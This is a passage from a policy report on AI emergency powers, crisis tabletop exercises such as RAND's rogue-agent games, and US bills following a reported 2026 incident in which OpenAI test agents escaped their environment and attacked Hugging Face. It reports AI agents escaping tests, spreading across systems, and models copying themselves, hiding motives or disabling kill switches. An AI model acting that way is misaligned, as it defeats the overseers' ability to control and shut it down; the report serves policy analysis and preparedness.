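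The obvious objection to these limits is that they could slow the response in the first hours, when speed matters most. The Cato Institute answers that none of them would stop a governor from responding at once. That is true of the vote and the expiry date, which take effect later. It is less clearly true of the independent finding. If the finding must come before the declaration, someone has to obtain the logs, work out what happened and persuade a committee while the model is still spreading.

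Under the FRONTIER Act, another 2026 bill, an outside inspector who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer the matter for a possible emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If an escaped model doubled its number of copies every six hours, one copy could become 4,096 in that time. A better rule might allow a provisional order on reasonable suspicion, limited to isolating the system and preserving evidence. The order would end after two or three days unless an independent body confirmed the danger.

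The Cato Institute was writing about state governors, but its limits can also be applied to CAIP's federal bill:

| CAIP's clause | Change under the limits | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The president declares an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security | An independent technical finding comes first | The new agency has the expertise, but its head would also be using the powers |
| The declaration lasts up to a year before Congress has to vote | It lapses after about 14 days without approval | Opponents could win by delaying the vote |
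| Congress may extend it | Each extension needs new evidence | Some of the evidence may be secret |
| Officials suspend permits, stop particular work and require precautions | Keep, for the system involved | Other developers may have the same fault |
| Officials seize weights and limit access to hardware | Remove, or allow only temporary custody | Investigators may need the weights, and the model may be running on the hardware |
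| Officials impose a general moratorium | Remove, or require a separate vote | Nobody may know at first which companies' models are dangerous |
| The agency's head takes any other necessary action | Remove | The crisis may need a tool that nobody listed |

The last clause is the hardest to judge. Its open-ended wording could later let officials do things legislators never intended, as section 215 of the PATRIOT Act did. But in 2008 similar wording let the US Treasury drop a poor plan and put money directly into the banks within two weeks. One compromise would be to limit the clause to the first 14 days and require officials to ask for any additional power by name after that.

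The 14-day vote also needs careful drafting. Congress took 13 days to pass the 2008 bank rescue, a minority of senators can normally block a bill, and many state legislatures meet for only part of the year. If an order simply lapsed without approval, a minority could end it by blocking the vote, even while copies of the model were still running. The draft should guarantee a simple-majority vote before the deadline and specify how absent legislators can take part. Congress would find these rules much easier to agree on before it knew which president and which company they would affect.

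## Tabletop exercises and crisis games

Deadlines such as 72 hours or 14 days rest on guesses about how much officials could find out and decide in that time. A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to check these guesses before a crisis. The organisers write a scenario, give each participant a role and describe how the crisis begins. The participants decide what to do, without touching real computers or giving real orders, then hear what happens next and decide again. Afterwards they review their mistakes and what they did not know.

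### A RAND game from start to finish

The American research organisation RAND runs a series of two-hour games called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that four groups played over two months, starting in the spring of 2025.

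The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player represents a department but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

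In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, then discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, including a shutdown of digital systems and military action against states that might be behind the attack. The facilitator asks the players what they would advise the president to do.

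The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The committee has to advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first decisions given what they now know. Some groups also work out what the government could have done before the attack.

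All four groups spent much of the first turn on who was to blame, because each answer called for a different response. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to keep China from moving against Taiwan while America was distracted. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while also working closely with it.

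Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is probably the most useful result for anyone writing a playbook, because it separates what officials can do on the first day from what has to wait until investigators find out who was responsible.

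The groups also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were most at risk or how to switch off some without switching off all. Many robots are imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to co-operate too. Players had nothing better to start from than the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, so they used that.

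In the second turn, every group tried to fight the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks it was relying on to organise the response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that the public would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

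### The rest of the RAND series

Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, counts 52 games in about a year, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the games averaged 13 or 14 players. He says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

Between June 2025 and February 2026, RAND ran 26 games about a period in which governments might lose technical control of AI while economies and public trust broke down. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The others were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, AI had advanced faster than governments' ability to manage it, and players had to respond immediately and then plan for the longer term. RAND collected players' views on the issues they would face and the capabilities and playbooks they would need.

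RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more games, held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acting as the Principals Committee. In this scenario, China runs a propaganda campaign that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and fears about AI safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

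The players struggled to work out in time what they were dealing with, because genuine protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage overlapped. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. They also noted that state and local officials could face the crisis first, without a clear way to coordinate with federal agencies. The researchers recommend naming a lead for responding to campaigns that cross state borders, agreeing with allies on how to attribute attacks jointly, and building partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

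The players also concluded that the propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. That is plausible, but no members of the public took part as themselves, so the game shows only what the players believed about the public.

Two further scenarios deal with a technological race and a biological threat. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the biological scenario.

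| Scenario | What players said they lacked | Plans they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (4 games) | Fast analysis of AI models, targeted shutdown, secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, a private channel to China | Public messages, international co-operation, shutting down infrastructure, continued research on AI for cyberdefence, rules for fighting an AI |
| Societal Warfare (7 games) | Quick attribution, a view into AI companies' work, links between federal and state officials | Managing risks and responding to incidents |
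| Two Moonshots (6 games) | A credible way to check whether a company has built AGI, fast analysis of AI threats | Ways of dealing with leading AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | Monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, early warning of disease, better intelligence | Ways of using those capabilities in a biological crisis |

### European ministers for an afternoon

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in each exercise. They had to respond to criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded the company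 that made the model.

This made the choice politically awkward, because ministers who restricted FlowGPT would be admitting their mistake and damaging a national champion. They also had no trustworthy way to measure how dangerous the model was, so they depended on what the company chose to tell them. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, which meant that any influence ministers had over FlowGPT's maker was of little use.

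Officials had no clear threshold for an emergency, so they debated whether they faced a national crisis or a serious incident for the cybersecurity agency to handle, which used up time that ministers needed for their response. Somani and colleagues had already found that companies' safety policies set no clear threshold either. Participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance, check how exposed their own systems were, and build enough expertise to evaluate a model without its maker's help. They also thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence.

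The officials discussed using the crisis as a policy window, funding lasting preparations while they had money, attention and political support. International negotiation was too slow to help them during the game, and they wanted arrangements that countries could activate quickly.

### Exercises with AI companies

In June 2024 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on a cyber incident involving an AI system. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours working through an imaginary incident at a Microsoft building in Virginia. CyberScoop counted 15 companies, and several foreign cyber agencies also took part.

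Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA learned from the exercise whom to call at the companies if an AI incident occurred, and the companies learned whom to call in government. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency then drafted a playbook and tested it in a second exercise, which added operators of critical infrastructure that were starting to use AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

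That order makes sense, because the people who would have to follow the plan could find its faults before it was final. But the objectives of both exercises concerned cyber incidents, so the exercises would have done little to prepare anyone for a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, which is the gap Grundy and Sadler found in Australia's arrangements.

Other games cover the years before a crisis. Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators have run it more than 40 times, usually has four teams playing AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers generally see a race emerge between the companies. Companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it less priority internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes attack the leader to stop it from deploying a very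 powerful AI.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, runs a longer exercise in which one player takes the part of the AI systems, whereas the organisers of Robot Insurgency decided in advance what the agents would do. A player trying to win can find a weakness in a containment plan that no scenario writer thought of. But the player may be a poor guide to a real AI, because they can only do what a human would think of. The group also used about 25 such exercises to help write AI 2027, so the exercises are not independent evidence for its forecast.

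### Rehearsing the political revolt

AI companies have been preparing for the political aftermath of a disaster as well as for the disaster itself. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them. They expect the cause to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

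OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but told Curi that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. She relies mostly on unnamed insiders, so it is hard to know how elaborate the planning is. Some of it involves stress-testing worst cases, but most of the effort seems to go into educating members of Congress.

The planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the November 2026 midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster. They expect this to be difficult because many members of Congress know little about AI, a slowdown could hurt an economy that now depends heavily on building data centres, and anyone can already download capable models. Each of these predictions would also give lobbyists a good argument against a shutdown.

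Curi writes that executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a first catastrophe. This is what Friedman advised doing before a crisis, and the executives have money and access. It isn't improper for a company to prepare its case, and legislators will need technical help from someone. But a committee whose staff have heard only from the companies will probably start from the companies' description of what went wrong.

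Governments have paid less attention to this stage. In the RAND games where players advise the president, nobody plays Congress, a grieving family or a company's lobbyist, and the game ends before anyone drafts a law. The organisers could add a third turn, set six months later, in which players choose among rival bills while investigators still disagree about the cause. A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, and cited 2008 and COVID-19. But the House rejected the 2008 bank rescue on its first vote, and a third turn could include a similar setback.

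### What games are good evidence for

Playing a game once can be enough to expose a gap. If a dozen experienced people cannot work out who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, they would probably have the same difficulty in a real attack. Games provide much weaker evidence of what officials would choose to do, because the choices made in a game depend on who is playing and what the organisers have told them.

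In the four Robot Insurgency games, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and 15 of those were junior. Only seven were current or former senior officials. In one group of 12, only one player had government experience. Smith and colleagues invited officials largely because their work touched on AI or they had shown an interest in it. In a real emergency, whoever held the relevant posts would make the decisions, and some of them might never have thought about runaway AI. The players in the European exercises were closer to the people who would decide in a real emergency, since all were senior officials, although they played ministers rather than themselves.

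Scenarios shape the findings too. Smith and colleagues put rapid attribution first among their conclusions, but they had written an opening turn in which nobody knew who the attacker was, so players were bound to ask. Their finding that the players' preferred responses ruled each other out was less predictable from the scenario. The European officials wanted their own means of evaluating AI models, but the organisers had put them in a crisis where they had none. Donors worried about catastrophic risks from AI provided some of the money for the Robot Insurgency games, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

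Attribution and independent expertise come up in nearly all of the games. RAND ran most of them in the same format, often with some of the same researchers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had run them.

Players' existing beliefs can also affect their advice. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice to the government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted aggressive action that bypassed normal procedure. Different players might have made a different recommendation in the same crisis.

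Players do not bear the consequences of their recommendations. Someone who recommends shutting down a city's power supply will not have to face the families of hospital patients. Players can also ask for secure communications, backup food systems and a weapon against rogue agents without saying which to buy first, so the lists in the table are a poor basis for a budget. However, the absence of consequences also lets officials admit ignorance or try an unpopular idea without damaging their careers.

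Two hours is also very short. Robot Insurgency skips the week between the first attack and the confirmation that AI agents were responsible. Real officials would spend that week short of sleep, reading contradictory reports and repeatedly revising their view of what was happening. A multi-day exercise like Crimson Contagion could test some of this, but few cabinet-level officials would give up the time.

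RAND plans to improve the method by giving some future players the tools that earlier players asked for, such as quick attribution, and by having players criticise playbooks written in advance. It could also choose at random which groups receive a playbook or a draft emergency law, then have judges who don't know which groups had one rate every group's decisions. With ten groups on each side, only a large effect would be detectable, but the experiment would directly test whether having a text ready improves decisions, which the studies of real disasters have not done.

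### Whether exercises improve the real response

Little research has tested whether exercises improve the response to a real emergency. Researchers mostly question participants soon after an exercise, and usually find that they feel more confident and know the plan better. In the few studies that follow participants into a real emergency, it is hard to isolate the effect of the exercises, because organisations that run them are probably better managed in other ways. The comparison of COVID-19 deaths across 183 countries found no clear link between deaths and how well a country exercised its plans.

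The individual cases suggest that how useful an exercise is depends on who has to act on its lessons. Rescue crews could use what they had practised in the Pam exercise during Hurricane Katrina because they carried out the rescues themselves, whereas mostly other people had to fill the gaps that Exercise Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exposed.

On that reasoning, the phone numbers swapped at CISA's exercise are the sort of result most likely to last until a real incident, provided somebody updates them when staff leave. Acting on a finding that the government cannot shut down infected robots is much harder, because someone has to pay for a solution, manufacturers have to build it in, and Congress may have to require it. Organisers who want an exercise to produce that kind of change should include the people who control the budget and assign each gap to a named official with a deadline for closing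 it.

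## What happened to prepared AI proposals after the incidents of 2026

The second half of 2026 offers a partial test of the argument for preparing. A frightening AI incident made national news in the United States when several proposals already existed, and legislators added more within weeks. The test is only partial because the incident killed nobody and happened less than four months before an election. By early December, California had enacted two relevant bills, while Congress had passed no bill on frontier AI safety.

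### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents advanced hacking tasks to measure their abilities, and they escaped the test environment. The agents ran on a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model it had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

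Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. More incidents followed, and by 6 August Representative Ted Lieu was citing them as a reason to pass his bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Political pressure seems to have peaked in September, and much of it came from people inside the industry. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry had to slow down. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation.

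### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. However, the sponsors' copy is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, so congressional staff had probably written the text before they knew about it.

The June restrictions on Anthropic's models are a more likely inspiration. The Commerce Department had imposed them through export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors complain that officials had to "awkwardly use an export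 law" to shut the models down. This is good evidence for preparing emergency powers, because officials lacked a suitable law and the one they used led to far more people losing access than it targeted.

The idea of a kill switch was older still. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a kill switch provision, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

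The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that run an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.

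After finding that such an incident has occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order the company to limit the system or shut it down. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it has obeyed. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

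The bill sets no expiry date for orders, although expiry dates are among the limits the Cato Institute wants on emergency powers. It also does not let the Secretary issue an order before an incident, even if a disaster is plainly coming.

### Whether the Act would have covered the attack

Lieu's office claimed that the bill addressed the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two reasons to doubt this. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. The article also interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

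The bill's text makes the second problem look smaller than the first. A company is covered only if it offers a system to others, and OpenAI would presumably qualify because of the models it already sells. A covered company must keep a kill switch for "a covered technology", which the bill defines only by the cost of computing. On this reading, OpenAI's unreleased model would be covered too. A company that had built a powerful model but sold nothing would not be covered.

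The testing exclusion is harder to get around. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

Even without the exclusion, the attack would have to fit one of the bill's four kinds of incident:

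| Kind of incident | Whether the attack fits |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down | No sign that anyone gave such an instruction in time |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage | No deaths, and no sign of damage on that scale |
| An AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring | Possibly |
| Loss of control, including pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend | Arguably, though critics such as Heidy Khlaaf say the models were doing what OpenAI had asked |

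The main powers would have made little difference in July anyway. The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI discovered its part in it, so there was nothing left to shut down. The 15-day reporting deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The bill's power to demand documents might have been more useful if officials had known which company to ask.

Congress could fix the exclusion with a short amendment, such as one ending it once a system acts outside its test environment. The Department of Homeland Security could not fix it alone, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and technology but not of a covered incident. There has been plenty of time for an amendment, as the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.

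A kill switch might also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. The bill would punish companies that don't keep the ability to stop their models, but it does not address copies running on other people's machines.

### The FRONTIER Act

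Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. The act revises part of their much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), date-stamped 2 June. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, confirms the connection.

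The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. The plan would have to cover the company's own use of a model as well as its release. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by government-licensed inspectors.

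This bill fits the Hugging Face attack better than the Kill Switch Act does. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exception for tests. The list's only testing exception is for models that deceive their developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether its agents had been out of control.

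Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The attack probably fell well short of that threshold, so officials would have received a report but lacked the power to stop anything. That seems about right, since the break-in hurt nobody.

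Even if Congress had passed the bill quickly, its main duties would not have taken effect in 2026, because developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their plans. A law that Congress passes during a crisis may do nothing about that crisis if companies and regulators need a year to prepare.

The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. At that point, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She has published a summary but had not released the text by 29 November.

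### Bills that senators proposed in September

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to build one in and would let them decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that requires no vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

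Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes the exchange between Paul and Kennedy. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and offered a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Zoë Baird had proposed a commission for much the same reason as Paul. Kennedy got neither the bill nor the study, although a committee that started work in September could have had findings ready for the new Congress.

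Paul's objection was partly about drafting, and a sponsor with a more developed text could have answered it. Lieu's bill, for example, has cost and revenue thresholds that would exempt most medical software. But better drafting would not have stopped Paul from blocking the bill, because the procedure lets a single senator do so for any reason.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, get into secure systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Existing models can arguably do some of this, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how many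 criteria a system had to meet.

The bill was new, but campaigners had been calling for a ban for years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a draft treaty in 2025. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency. A bill this sweeping may still be useful if it makes the FRONTIER Act look moderate. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the bill, reportedly plans a separate one that would ban models capable of improving themselves until safeguards are in place.

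Two other Senate proposals began earlier. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal's bill for federal testing of advanced AI dates from September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on a bill that built on one from the previous Congress. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* called this the only bill with a chance before 2027. Five days later, its sponsors had still not released it, and Thune would not predict whether it would "get any traction".

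### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, two weeks after House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The accord relies largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The accord also leaves open the possibility of regulation later.

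The accord appears to have been new, but its main idea, outside audits, was already a requirement of the FRONTIER Act. Under the accord, the companies promised such audits but faced no legal penalty for failing to carry them out. They were also privately rehearsing for a public revolt at about this time, so they had reason to want a modest alternative ready.

A president and six executives can reach an agreement quickly because they don't need anyone else's consent, and any of them can abandon it for the same reason. The accord may have relieved some of the pressure for a law, though Congress had made little progress before anyone signed it.

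### State laws and a new House caucus

Illinois's governor had signed an AI law, SB 315, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure could not have prompted it. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, but both had been before the legislature since early 2025. As first written, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither law includes the kill switch from SB 1047.

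The attack may have helped these bills, particularly because OpenAI dropped its opposition to four Californian bills at about the same time. But California's legislature often passes technology bills in late summer, and Newsom might have signed these two anyway. On 18 November the state also issued a set of recommendations, which have no effect until someone acts on them.

In November a group of House members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. Lau and colleagues report that it already has more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress.

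This is a sensible response to the confusion of July and close to what Anton Leicht had asked for. But a caucus is an informal group of legislators and can't compel anyone to answer its questions, so its usefulness will depend on whether companies volunteer information that embarrasses them.

### Which responses existed beforehand

| Response | Origin | Introduced or adopted | Latest status found |
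|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Text dated 13 July; similar idea in California's SB 1047 of 2024 | 23 July | In House committee, 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | June discussion draft | 23 July | Trahan is rewriting it; no new text by 29 November |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | 2025 | Not passed by early December |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Bill from the previous Congress | Still unreleased in mid-September | Not passed by early December |
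| AI Emergency Button Act | Apparently new | September | Paul blocked it, 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New bill, older campaign | September | Not passed by early December |
| White House accord | New text, older idea of outside audits | 29 September | In effect, voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Older than the disclosure | Before 21 July | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills from 2025 | September | Law |
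| California's recommendations | Published after the attack | 18 November | Not binding |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | New | November | More than two dozen members |

The two California bills are the only binding measures in the table that became law after the attack, and both existed well before it. This fits the claim that governments in a hurry use what they already have, but the support is weak because older bills in Congress got no further than new ones. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been ready for ten months when the attack happened, and it did not get a vote.

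Preparation may have helped coalitions more than it helped legislation. Five advocacy groups had endorsed the Kill Switch Act by the day its sponsors introduced it. The proposal that compared the moment to February 2020 helped some groups respond, according to its author, though nobody has checked this independently. But none of the endorsements in Lieu's announcement mentions the bill's main fault, the testing exclusion.

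### Why Congress had passed nothing by December

President Trump was opposed. In September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Johnson, who had great influence over which bills reached a vote in the House, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

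The administration had been just as hostile before the attack. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. This is only one primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning.

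Congress also had little time. When OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball (2026) in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. They still had to pass a budget. By mid-September the window to act before the election was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. But Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 44 days after the September 11 attacks, so a crowded calendar stops only bills that leaders don't consider urgent. Several senators said that Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

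The third obstacle was a dispute over whether federal law should override state law, which began long before the attack. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan's draft then proposed a three-year ban (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and apply their general laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

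Companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state definitions would hurt smaller firms most. Fiefia replies that states need to be free to respond to new dangers because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to add their own.

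The same kind of dispute held up the American oil spill law for years, until supporters of a single national system gave way. Trahan has moved much faster towards a similar concession. In her November summary, the bill would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. That should win over some Democrats and safety groups, but it removes what the industry and many Republicans wanted from the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether companies would accept this, since they could still face different rules in each state.

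### The AI bills that did move

Congress made more progress on other AI questions. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The bill still needed a final vote. Members of both parties were also trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported this.

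The push for chip limits followed a different focusing event. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive at a major Nvidia customer, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Several chip bills were already in circulation, and legislators revised them to fit the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so supporters of the limits don't need to find time for a separate vote. If the limits pass, this will be a clearer case of a scandal reviving stalled bills than anything that followed the Hugging Face attack.

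### What the midterms may change

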